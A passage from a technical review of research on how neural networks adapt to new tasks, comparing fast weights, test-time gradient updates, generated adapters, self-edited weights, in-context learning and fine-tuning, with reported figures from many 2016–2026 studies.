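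In another test, a network trained on half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories began to receive pictures from all of them. After a tenth of a pass through the data, or roughly 130 pictures per category, the system recognized 46% of test pictures from the new categories. Ordinary training of the last layer reached 16%, and lookup without any weight change reached 40%, so lookup accounted for most of the early gain. The temporary weight change helped more later and added 13 points after three passes.

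A reversal is harder for such a memory. If inputs look the same before and after the shift, the nearest neighbors of a new input include old examples whose answers are now wrong. The memory overwrites its oldest entries first, so a full memory of 5,000 examples, the best size in the researchers' language tests, would hold mostly outdated answers until 2,500 new examples had replaced old ones. This problem did not arise with the scrambled digits because pictures from different tasks do not look alike.

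### Weights that change with every input

*Representation Memorization for Fast Learning New Knowledge without Forgetting* (2021) adds a second temporary change to this method, based on a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Research on fast weights had used similar rules for decades. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) described a pair of networks, one of which has slow weights, learns by gradient descent, and outputs changes to the other's weights. These changes can be large at every step.

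In one of Schmidhuber's tests, the pair of networks had to remember which of three parking slots a car was in while irrelevant signals came and went. After up to 6,000 training steps, noticing the slot a single time created a strong temporary connection between the question "where is my car?" and that slot. He noted in *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992) that a single weight may then store what would otherwise occupy a whole unit.

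One version of the method builds each weight change as a product. The slow network produces two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and the update is

W(new) = W(old) + v kᵀ

where v kᵀ is the outer product, a table that contains every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. Multiplying W by a query q then returns v times (k·q), so a query that matches the key retrieves the value. For example, storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under the key (0, 1) gives W = (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) returns 5.

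If the correct value for (1, 0) then changes to 9, the update adds 9 to the old entry and the query returns 14, which was never correct. A memory that only adds therefore works poorly after an abrupt shift, and researchers have tried two remedies.

Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, let old entries fade. With h as the network's current activity, their fast weights A follow

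A(new) = 0.95 × A(old) + 0.5 × h hᵀ

so a stored pattern loses half its strength in about 14 steps. They tested recall with strings of letters and digits such as c9k8j3f1, followed by one of the letters, here c, for which the answer is 9. With 20 units, a recurrent network with fast weights got 1.8% of the answers wrong, and an LSTM got 61% wrong. With 100 units, neither made any errors. Fast weights helped the small network because 20 units have 400 connections among them, which can store much more than 20 activities.

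Ba and colleagues also argue that brains need something like this. Activity in a neuron lasts about 10 milliseconds unless the network sustains it, and lasting synaptic change takes minutes to hours. Working memory operates on timescales between these, and short-term changes in synapses could support it.

The second remedy corrects the old entry. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, first read out the value currently stored under the key and then write only the difference:

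W(new) = W(old) + β (v − W(old) k) kᵀ

With β = 1, the entry moves from 5 to 9 in one step. The one-weight network followed the same rule, w + 0.2x(y − wx), but with the rate fixed at 0.2. Here the network computes β for each input, so it can learn when to replace an entry and when to keep it.

Fast weights also remove much of the distinction between context and weights. An attention layer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. If it uses the raw products of its comparisons, as in the construction that carries out gradient descent, its output for a query q is

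v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q

The left side uses a list of stored activity, and the right side uses a weight matrix that the network builds with one write per token. Schlag and colleagues show that linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation, is therefore a fast-weight network, apart from a normalization step. Because the two sides are always equal, nobody could tell from the outputs whether such a network had adapted through its context or through its weights. The list grows with the text, while the matrix stays the same size, and its stored associations start to interfere with each other once there are more of them than a key has dimensions.

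If keys and values have 1,000 entries each, a single write changes a million numbers after one example. This contradicts the premise that changing many parameters takes many examples. One write is enough because the network has already learned, through slow training, which keys and values to produce.

### Layers that keep learning

Test-time training (TTT) layers and a related design called Titans replace the matrix with a small network. Gradient steps train this network to reproduce the stored values as the text comes in. Every token uses the whole network, so a large memory takes a lot of computation.

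*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) avoids this problem with a memory of 262,144 slots, of which each token uses only eight. After each chunk of text, a gradient step moves the contents of the slots used toward the values they should have returned. Three such layers add about 400 million parameters to a 112-million-parameter model but increase the number used per token by only 4%. The models still ran at about a third of their original speed, mainly because software for sparse operations is less mature.

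Zhao and Jones hid number codes in long texts and asked models to retrieve one of them. Models with the new memory but no unrestricted attention often found fewer than 10% of the codes after one reading and more than half after a second. They also kept working on texts of 128,000 tokens after training on sequences of only 4,000.

The researchers then froze the slow weights and let the fast ones adapt to six kinds of text in turn: mathematics problems, court opinions, philosophy papers, medical articles, chat logs about software, and patents. After each stage of 4 million tokens, they measured the loss on another 4 million tokens of every kind. The loss on the current kind of text fell each time, but the gains often vanished as the model moved on to other kinds.

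The size of the memory helps explain this. In one stage, the model accesses eight slots for each of four million tokens. That makes 32 million accesses, or about 120 per slot, which gives the model many chances to rewrite the entire memory. The researchers measured adaptation only at the end of each stage, so its speed is unknown. The fast weights protected the slow weights, which never changed, but were themselves overwritten.

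### Gradient steps on the text at hand

Dynamic evaluation applies ordinary gradient descent to the text a model is processing. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) motivates the method with the example of handwriting, which usually keeps the same style within a document. The model predicts a segment, is scored on that prediction, takes a gradient step on the segment, and moves on to the next. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) applied the same method to transformers. The text needs no added labels because each new word is the correct answer to the model's last prediction. By contrast, a network that diagnoses patients gets no such feedback until someone confirms the diagnosis.

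In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) tested the idea on current models. After every 128 tokens, the model took one gradient step on the output matrices of the feedforward layers in its last quarter. Its context held only about the last 2,000 tokens, and its weights returned to their original values at the start of each document.

On books, test-time updates lowered the loss of three models with standard attention by 5% to 8%. The loss of the smallest, with 1.7 billion weights, fell from 3.09 to 2.92. Giving the frozen model 32,000 tokens of context instead barely changed its loss. The updates already helped in the first tenth of a book, which allows for only about 25 steps. In an 8-billion-weight model, the adjustable matrices contain 453 million weights, so gradient descent can evidently make useful changes to that many weights after a few thousand tokens.

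The same step lowered the loss by less than 1% in models that use linear attention in three of every four layers. Saka's explanation is that these layers' fast weights already make the adjustment. The two groups come from different releases, so attention may not be the only relevant difference between them, but the result fits the mathematics.

The models learned style and vocabulary this way, but not facts. On one recall test, a 4-billion-weight model scored 84% with the whole document in context and 32% with only the last 2,000 tokens. After weight updates on the whole document, it scored 31%. To store facts, Saka had to repeat each one 20 times. After 30 such facts, the model's score on school-level math problems had dropped from 86.5% to 48.5%. About two thirds of the loss came from answers that no longer followed the required format, and the rest from worse reasoning.

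A different training signal avoided most of this damage. Saka put a rule in the model's prompt, recorded how the model classified a set of examples, and trained a low-rank adapter to reproduce those classifications without the rule. The model then applied the rule almost as well as when the rule was in its prompt. Its math score did not change, although a comparable update had moved the weights further than training on the 30 facts had. The damage from a weight update therefore depends heavily on what the model trains on.

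Some newer systems prepare a model in advance for updates during use. In-Place TTT, for example, uses the feedforward output matrices as fast weights and trains the whole model to use them. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Select-TTT*, found that this design writes every chunk of text with equal strength, so irrelevant passages dilute the ones that matter for a question. Their version raises the learning rate for chunks relevant to the question and lowers it for the others.

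*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) examines another difficulty, which arises when a model learns from text it wrote itself. The model's weights affect what it writes next, and training on that text changes the weights, so a mistake can become a training example that makes the same mistake more likely.

### Adapters from a single reading

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs weights for another network. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) and *SHINE* (2026) both train one to turn a document into a low-rank adapter like those LoRA learns by gradient descent.

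*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes how the first system works. The frozen language model reads the document, and the hypernetwork converts the resulting activations into a table of numbers for each layer. A final linear step turns each table into the two thin matrices of that layer's adapter. With the adapter loaded, the model answers questions as if the document were in its prompt. The designs differ mainly in how they read the document. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that Doc-to-LoRA generates each layer's adapter separately, whereas its own method generates them all together.

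Training the hypernetwork is the slow part. In SHINE, the hypernetwork first learns to encode a text as an adapter from which the model can reconstruct the text, and then to produce adapters that let the model answer questions about a text that is not in its context. After that, each new document takes one pass and no gradient steps. The adapter changes many weights based on one document, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

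But a system that receives a stream of documents cannot keep one of these adapters for each document indefinitely. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied how to combine them. Adapters that come from ordinary fine-tuning on different documents point in nearly unrelated directions, but generated ones have much in common. Adding two generated adapters would double the shared part, while averaging them would halve what is specific to each document. Yang and colleagues got better results by combining the hypernetwork's intermediate values and generating a single adapter from the combination.

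### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used neither gradient descent nor a hypernetwork. They gave a language model access to its own weights and let it change them by writing code. The software blocked gradients and optimizers. The model could inspect its weights, and it had 20 runs to test its edits on practice problems or examine its activity.

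In the repair test, the researchers damaged a copy of a 27-billion-weight model. They replaced eight neighboring rows in the feedforward output matrix of layer 30 (of 64) with random numbers whose spread was 200 times that of the matrix's normal entries. The copy then solved none of the 200 math problems in the final test. The undamaged model had to repair the copy and was told only that some values were corrupt.

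The model first tested edits to the earliest layers, which did not help. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in layer 30 and at most 162 times the median in any other matrix. The model capped every weight above 15 times the median in that matrix and 19 others. The copy then solved 33% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the layer 30 matrix would have brought it to 55%, so the model found the fault but weakened its repair by changing the other 19 matrices unnecessarily.

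The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on written math problems. On six image benchmarks, it raised the copy's accuracy from 7% to 70%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy.

The model also improved its undamaged weights. Many of its wrong answers came from reasoning that reached the length limit. It submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew its edits in the other five. The best edit raised one setting by the same amount in all linear-attention layers, and accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

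Smaller models from the same family did not manage either task.

| Model size (weights) | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Withdrew its edits, which had reduced its score to zero in its own tests | 0% before and after |
| 9 billion | Submitted an edit that took accuracy from 47.5% to 0% | 0% before and after |
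| 27 billion | Up to 6.6 points better | From 0% to 33% |

The 4- and 9-billion-weight models added random noise to their weights and guessed again when that failed, while the largest model measured its own activity and revised its edits after each test. Each smaller model had only one session per task, so the table shows a clear difference between these sessions but doesn't establish the size at which the ability appears.

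A damaged matrix is not a distribution shift, because the problems and their correct answers stayed the same. The damage was also extreme. Noise 60 times the normal spread barely affected the model, so the researchers had to use stronger noise, which made the fault easy to find with the right measurement. Still, the experiment shows that a model can diagnose a fault from evidence in its context and use that diagnosis to make a lasting change to the weights. The repair changed 0.013% of the weights in the matrices it touched.

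### How the methods bear on the argument

The argument from many parameters has four premises: (1) adapting through weights changes many parameters, (2) changing many parameters takes many examples, (3) it also overwrites earlier learning, and (4) a small context avoids both problems. Premise 3 has the strongest support. Later kinds of text replaced earlier ones in the fast weights, and adding 30 new facts damaged a model's arithmetic. The methods that avoid overwriting discard the change, reset the weights for each document, or keep the new material in a separate store, which needs some way to identify the entry that applies.

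| Method | What changes | Evidence needed | How long the change lasts | Premise it weakens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episodic reinforcement learning | A list of stored experiences | One experience | Until newer entries replace it | 4: the store is fast but large |
| Memory-based Parameter Adaptation | The weights of the output layers | A set of retrieved examples | One prediction | 2 and 3: the steps are large, and the system undoes them |
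| Fast weights and linear attention | A whole matrix | One input | Until it fades or the sequence ends | 2: one example changes every entry |
| Fast-weight Product Key Memory | Eight slots per token in each memory layer | One chunk of text per update | Until later text overwrites it | 1: each token changes few parameters |
| Dynamic evaluation | Up to all the weights | A few thousand tokens, for style | Usually one document | 2: many weights improve within about 25 steps |
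| Document-generated adapters | A low-rank addition to many layers | One document | As long as the adapter stays loaded | 2 and 3: there are no gradient steps, and the original weights stay intact |
| Self-rewriting | A few chosen weights or settings | Up to 20 runs, each with many problems | Until someone reverses it | 1: a diagnosis can replace a broad update |

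## Context and weight updates compared in language models

Researchers can put a set of sentences in a language model's prompt, or fine-tune its weights on them, and then ask the same questions. The results seem to conflict unless we separate four outcomes: speed, again counted in examples; generalization, or how well the model answers questions that differ from those examples; final performance, the level it reaches when examples are plentiful; and retention, how much of its earlier ability survives. Few experiments measure all four.

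### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, which could not have appeared in its earlier training. They either put the facts in the prompt with the questions, or fine-tuned the model on the facts for 200 to 1,000 steps and then asked the questions without the facts in the prompt. With that much training, the comparison mainly measures generalization.

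One dataset, from earlier work by Berglund and colleagues, contains 3,600 statements about fictional celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*." The test reversed the order, giving the description and asking which of four names fits. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, although guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The training data also included celebrities whose names came at the ends of sentences, after their descriptions. The fine-tuned model always preferred those names, whatever the description.

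A likely reason is that a weight update for one input changes the answer to another only to the extent that the gradients for the two inputs align. Completing a sentence that starts with a name and completing one that starts with a film title involve different inputs and outputs, so learning one may not improve the other. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use attention to find it from either the name or the title.

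Context had a smaller advantage on 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the test asked how glon compare with femp. A long prompt full of unfamiliar words seems harder to use. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy from context fell substantially.

The same paper tested simple logic with 69 syllogisms. For example, given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because word associations are enough to solve some forms of syllogism, but context did much better.

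The largest test described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The structure came from the real world, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Context again did better than fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning alone got some reversals right, probably because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusions. Neither method did well on categories when the articles stated only which larger category they belonged to. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only one article in eight, since longer prompts caused interference. The articles repeat some facts, but the prompt still contained less information than the fine-tuning data.

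On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse when it learned from context than when it learned from fine-tuning. The researchers did not try other model families or models that reason at length before they answer.

Tang, Wang and Zhang report in *Knowledge is Not Enough* that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on correct answers, often updates the facts a model stores without reliably improving its ability to answer questions or make decisions with them.

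### Fine-tuning on inferences made in context

Context and weight updates can also be used in sequence. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model read the training data in its prompt and write out inferences from it, which they then added to the fine-tuning data. In one method, the model rephrased and reversed individual sentences. In another, it was given the entire dataset and asked for the consequences of one document in light of the others.

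Fine-tuning on the expanded data did about as well as learning from context on the celebrities, and in many cases better on the animal categories. It also improved answers to rephrased versions of the training facts. The original data already implied every added statement, so the gain came from extra computation before training. This is evidence that limited storage in the weights did not cause fine-tuning's poor generalization, because the same weights could store the reversed facts once training included them.

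Expanded fine-tuning requires the model to make inferences before anyone knows which questions will come up, and each weight update still takes training time. After an abrupt shift, the model would therefore still need to rely on context at first, though expanded fine-tuning could follow.

### From a few examples to a few hundred

Lampinen and colleagues tested how well models learn a procedure from context and from fine-tuning, using an invented operation that resembles taking a derivative, in which, for example, 64^x becomes x^64. Context generally did better with few examples, but its performance hardly changed as more were added, while fine-tuning kept improving.

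In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues found the same pattern across 23 difficult reasoning tasks, using Gemma-2 models of three sizes. They also tested a method that combines the two routes by fine-tuning the model on prompts that contain worked examples and including examples in the prompt at test time. The table gives average accuracy on new questions.

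| Model size (weights) | Examples available | Context only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 30 | 37.2% | 27.3% | 55.3% |
| 9 billion | 30 | 57.1% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| 27 billion | 30 | 64.6% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| 2 billion | About 150 | 37.6% | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| 9 billion | About 150 | 56.6% | 69.7% | 78.7% |
| 27 billion | About 150 | 64.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% |

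With 30 examples, adapting through context outperformed fine-tuning at every model size, but with 150, fine-tuning did better. The 120 additional examples did not improve the results from context, even though the researchers reported its best result over several prompt lengths. The combined method performed best in every row, so it had both the speed of context and the better final performance of fine-tuning.

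The number of trainable weights mattered only when examples were scarce. With 30 examples, switching the 9-billion-weight model from full fine-tuning to LoRA raised its accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1%, slightly above context alone. With 150 examples, the two methods differed by half a point. This supports the premise that changing many weights takes many examples, but LoRA's 6.3-point gain at 30 examples was much smaller than the 16 points that the combined method added.

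On some tasks, models learn from fewer examples through weight updates than through context. One such task is to track the running parity of 20 zeros and ones, writing "even" or "odd" after each digit. With 300 examples in its prompt, the 27-billion-weight model's accuracy stayed at or below about 2%. Fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples, and the combined method needed about 30.

Bornschein and colleagues also tested a near-reversal by swapping "yes" and "no" in a task about following directions. Fine-tuning worked significantly better, with and without examples in the prompt, when the training examples and test questions included a short warning that all the answers were flipped. An instruction can thus give a network information it would otherwise have to infer from many corrected answers.

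Whether context or fine-tuning is faster also depends on the task. Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, gave a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights 64 or 128 examples of each of 13 tasks. For labeling the grammar of words, context was best with 64 examples, and fine-tuning had nearly caught up by 128. In naming parts of speech, context scored 83.5% with a single example and 89.4% with 128. For planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, both full fine-tuning and LoRA did far better than context. A likely reason is that the model had already learned grammar from its training texts and only needed to find out which labels to use, whereas it could not yet plan.

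Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to remove such differences by using formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as all correctly nested sequences of brackets. A model passes the test if it gives a string from the language a higher probability than a string outside it. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on strings like those the model had learned from, but the two did equally well on strings of a different kind. In-context results also varied much more between models and depended on which symbols the language used.

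These findings are compatible with those of Lampinen and colleagues because the tasks differ. Recognizing more strings from a language requires learning its rule from many cases, while reversing a fact requires using one known statement in a new way. Having the statement in context helps most with the second kind of task.

### What fine-tuning on few examples costs

Bohnet and colleagues measured retention with general-knowledge questions. At a learning rate of 0.001, full fine-tuning on 64 examples of grammar labeling taught the model the skill, but its accuracy on the questions fell to zero. The model began to label the words of its instructions instead of following them. A rate of 0.0001 avoided severe forgetting, but the model didn't learn the task.

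LoRA learned the skill from 64 examples and left general knowledge nearly intact, but it failed with 16, which were enough for full fine-tuning. Training it longer on more data caused forgetting, and with 512 examples its accuracy on the general questions fell below 20%. Learning from context caused no lasting forgetting.

The total loss of general abilities under full fine-tuning is partly a result of the setup. The researchers chose standard settings and did not stop training early, so that they could watch forgetting develop, and they reported single runs. The result shows how quickly a careless update can destroy general abilities, but it does not show that every effective update must do so.

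### When context or fine-tuning should win

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, derived conditions that account for much of this pattern. They measure the value of a set of examples in bits saved on new questions. Saving one bit means that the model gives the right answer twice the probability it did before. For either route, the average saving equals

information stored about the new questions + correction of general expectations − loss from imperfect use

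The correction includes the answer format and the range of possible labels. Even examples with random labels can provide it. The loss arises when a model has information but does not fully use it.

The first term has a different limit for each route. A prompt can hold only the examples that fit in the model's window, and a fine-tuned model can store no more than the capacity of its trainable weights. This leads to the following conditions:

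- Fine-tuning must be better if it already saves more than the examples in the window could possibly be worth.
- Context must be better if it already saves more than the trainable weights could possibly store, plus the correction. If the window is full, more data will never let such a fine-tuned model catch up.
- If all the examples fit in the window, fine-tuning can win only by as much as the model fails to use what is in its prompt.

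To test the conditions, Chlon and Huang trained a transformer with 104,194 weights on regression problems with eight unknown coefficients. The context window held the last 16 examples. With 32 examples available, fine-tuning saved 0.9 bits on a block of 16 new cases. With 1,024 examples, it saved 10.7 bits, close to the limit of 11.5 for any method. Adaptation through context stopped improving once the window was full, and fine-tuning was ahead by the time 256 examples were available. With an eight-example window, fine-tuning was ahead by the time 128 were available.

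When all the examples fit in the window, using context beat updating the weights by 2.7 to 7.0 bits. Every fine-tuning schedule the researchers tried made predictions worse than leaving the weights unchanged. But this network had been trained specifically to learn such problems in context, whereas GPT-2, an older language model, had not. On passages that fit easily in the window, fine-tuning GPT-2 beat prompting it by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, which suggests that GPT-2 used its prompt poorly.

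The conditions assume that all examples and questions come from one unchanging task. After an abrupt shift, the number of examples from the current task starts again from zero. In the regression example with the 16-example window, fine-tuning would not have time to overtake learning from context in blocks of 100 examples, but it would be ahead for most of each block of 10,000. Fine-tuning would also start from weights adapted to the previous task, and learning from context would be less accurate until the old examples had left the window.

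### Changing domains and changing facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on tasks that change in stages. All but one test used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, without its extended reasoning mode. The methods fall into four groups:

- GEPA and ACE leave the weights alone. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score well, and ACE maintains a list of written advice.
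- SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. SDFT adds a pull toward the model's own outputs from the previous stage.
- GRPO and SDPO are forms of reinforcement learning. GRPO rewards correct answers among several attempts, and SDPO trains the model to prefer its better attempts to its worse ones.
- Cartridges compresses documents into a small learned addition to the context, and In-Place TTT updates some weights during use.

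In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then about biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised accuracy on finance by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE did much the same. SDFT learned more slowly but was the only method that ended at or above its starting level in all three domains. Each domain required a different answer format, and answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may be lost formatting. An old prompt is also easy to restore if someone has kept it and knows when to use it.

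Ordinary fine-tuning was limited to about 16 weight updates per stage. The researchers set the learning rate to one millionth because the model collapsed in roughly one stage at ten times that rate. The results therefore show how these methods perform with few updates at a safe learning rate, not the best they could do with more training.

The test closest to an abrupt shift used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers trained the model on 500 changed facts per stage, scored it on 50, and used 50 unchanged facts to check for damage. Scores range from 0 to 1.

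GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA's optimizer received rewards on the validation facts, so its score may be higher than it would be on other facts. GRPO did best among the methods that update weights, gaining 1.6 points on average across the stages and 6.2 points in its best stage, without the damage that the others did to scores on unchanged facts. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers concluded that methods anchored to a model's old beliefs struggle to revise them.

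The gains are small for a test with 50 facts per stage, each worth two points. The paper also does not state whether those 50 facts were among the 500 in training. If they were not, training could not have taught the model the new answers.

An appendix to the same study repeats the test after removing edits that only changed wording or formatting, and gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT and SDPO no longer damaged knowledge of unchanged facts, so the original finding was probably due to noisy data. Reinforcement learning still did slightly better on changed facts. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for SDPO's untrained baseline, and most other methods stayed at the baseline.

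Independently of this test, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Retain or to Adapt?* that prioritizing the retention of old knowledge can impede real-time adaptation when conditions keep changing.

Reinforcement learning did badly when the feedback was unreliable. The model trained on one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020, to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO's accuracy dropped on both past and future years, probably because it reinforced guesses that happened to be right. GEPA and ACE also did worse on future years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. However, after training on 2019, the only future year left is 2020, which has 50 test reports. An accuracy of 62% would then mean 31 correct answers, against 25 expected from guessing, which is weak evidence of a real trend.

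The last test used chains of actions in web applications, where each step depends on the one before. On three-step chains in Gmail, ACE's written advice raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. The advice came from 25 to 30 practice chains, with no separate test set, so the model may have practiced some of the chains it was tested on. Supervised fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-weight model's success rate from 0% to 40.0%, but it needed 1,360 successful demonstrations from a larger model. Written advice required far less experience, though the comparison is inexact because the models differed.

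### Training prompts and weights together

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) combines fast learning in the prompt with slow learning in the weights. Its method, Fast-Slow Training, alternates between GEPA, which improves the prompts, and reinforcement learning, which updates the weights. Every six weight updates, GEPA tests the current prompts on upcoming problems. A separate model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, reads the attempts, diagnoses the failures and edits the prompts. GEPA keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems, and the model trains with all of them during the next six updates.

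The researchers compared Fast-Slow Training with reinforcement learning alone, mostly training Qwen3-8B, on three kinds of task. In CodeIO, the model gives the output of a computer program. In HoVer-hard, it writes searches that help check a factual claim. The third kind is math problems. Fast-Slow Training matched the best accuracy of reinforcement learning alone in 3.0 times fewer steps on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and 1.4 times fewer on math.

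Even counting the attempts used to test prompts, the method needed 51% fewer attempts on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and 16% fewer on math. On CodeIO, it took a third as many steps, but each step took about twice as long, so it saved about a third of the elapsed time. The gain on math was the smallest, perhaps because the starting model there was worse at following instructions and almost all the improvement came from its weights.

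To estimate final performance, Tiwari and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and used the level where the curve flattens. Fast-Slow Training had a higher estimated ceiling than reinforcement learning alone on every task: 47.4% against 43.0% on CodeIO, 49.2% against 46.4% on math, and 25.0% against 17.3% on HoVer-hard. The HoVer-hard gap looks too large, because in another comparison in the same paper reinforcement learning alone reached 19.7%, above its estimated ceiling. Fast-Slow Training reached 22.9% in that comparison, and this measured lead of about three points is the safer figure.

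Part of that performance depends on the prompt. The CodeIO model trained with both methods scored 43.1% with its prompt but 25.1% without it, well below the 38.1% that reinforcement learning alone achieved. On other tasks, without any optimized prompt, the two kinds of model did about equally well.

The most striking difference appeared when the task changed during training. One experiment had 200 training steps each on HoVer, CodeIO and physics questions. On CodeIO, both methods started at 18.5%. Reinforcement learning alone peaked at 21.1%, while Fast-Slow Training finished the stage at 39.8%.

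The gap probably came from loss of plasticity. Retention does not explain it, because all the methods kept 44% to 46% accuracy on HoVer to the end. Neither replaying examples from earlier tasks nor penalizing movement away from the original model helped with CodeIO. In a separate test, a model that had trained on math with reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0% on HoVer-hard and stayed there for the rest of the 400 steps, while one from Fast-Slow Training learned almost as well as a fresh model.

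Changing the order of the tasks reduced Fast-Slow Training's advantage over reinforcement learning alone. With physics first and HoVer last, Fast-Slow Training still did much better on CodeIO (37.1% against 23.8%), but reinforcement learning alone did better on HoVer (49.0% against 45.6%). On a series of six easier tasks, both methods learned every task, and Fast-Slow Training finished 4.5 points ahead on average.

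All of this adaptation took more than a few examples. Fast-Slow Training needed about 80 steps to come close to its best performance on CodeIO. With 256 attempts per step, plus those for testing prompts, that is roughly 30,000 attempts at about 2,600 problems.

Models trained with reinforcement learning do not always retain earlier tasks as well as they did here. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models that handle both images and text still forget severely when they learn a varied series of reasoning tasks this way.

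### How much the text feedback contributes

The two halves of Fast-Slow Training learn from different information. Weight updates use only a score for each attempt. GEPA, which updates the prompt, also uses the full text of the attempts, including the reasoning and the errors, and a more capable model interprets that text. If the prompt improves faster than the weights, the reason may therefore be better feedback rather than any advantage of context.

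The difference is greatest when success is rare. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the outcome of an attempt provides only about 0.01 bits of information on average. A written account of where the attempt went wrong can provide much more. Tiwari and colleagues tested such a case, in which a model had to find a 20-node path through a graph and got no credit unless every node was right. Before training, the model failed all 50 test problems, with 16 tries at each. Reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps, while Fast-Slow Training began to earn rewards around step 50, after GEPA had turned the errors into advice.

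On ordinary tasks, several comparisons help to separate the sources of the gain. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| Original model with an optimized prompt | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| Prompt optimized once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with the model's own reflections on past attempts | 37.9% | 18.0% |
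| Fast-Slow Training | 43.7% | 22.9% |

Optimizing the prompt with text feedback before reinforcement learning improved the original model by more than seven points on both tasks, but this advantage disappeared by the end of training. The model eventually learned the same things through weight updates based on scores alone. On HoVer-hard, the advantage still disappeared when the initial prompt was optimized with a larger budget.

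Optimizing a prompt after reinforcement learning recovered more. On HoVer-hard, it raised the trained model's score from 16.4% to 19.3%, compared with 21.2% for Fast-Slow Training under the same scoring method. This closed about 60% of the gap without training the prompt and weights together. On CodeIO, it closed only about a quarter of the gap.

Text feedback appears to matter most when the task changes. In the three-task run, optimizing the prompt once at the start of each task and then freezing it raised the final CodeIO score from 20.4% to 34.2%, about two thirds of the gain from Fast-Slow Training, which reached 40.6%. However, this version used information about when each task began, while Fast-Slow Training updated its prompts on a fixed schedule without it.

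These figures still do not isolate the effect of the text. The optimized prompts also contain GPT-5.2's knowledge of programming or searching, and the version in which the model reflected on its own attempts had neither GPT-5.2's help nor a prompt optimizer. A direct test would run the same optimizer with scores alone, and separately train the weights on GPT-5.2's written corrections. Without those two runs, the threefold reduction in steps reflects the combined effect of context, richer feedback and a stronger teacher.

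## Where adaptation through context breaks down

The fourth premise of the argument from many parameters is that a small context avoids both slow learning and forgetting. This can fail when training did not prepare the network for the new task, when evidence about the old task stays in the prompt, when the context grows long, or when the context disappears.

### Tasks that training did not prepare

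Context selects or combines abilities already in a network's weights. Suppose a transformer was trained only on curves of the form A sin(x + φ), and its prompt contains the pairs (0, 0) and (π/2, π/2) from the straight line y = x. Within the sine family, the first pair gives A sin φ = 0 and the second gives A cos φ = π/2, so the predicted output at x = π is 0, while the correct output is π. More examples would not help much, because no curve in the family matches y = x.

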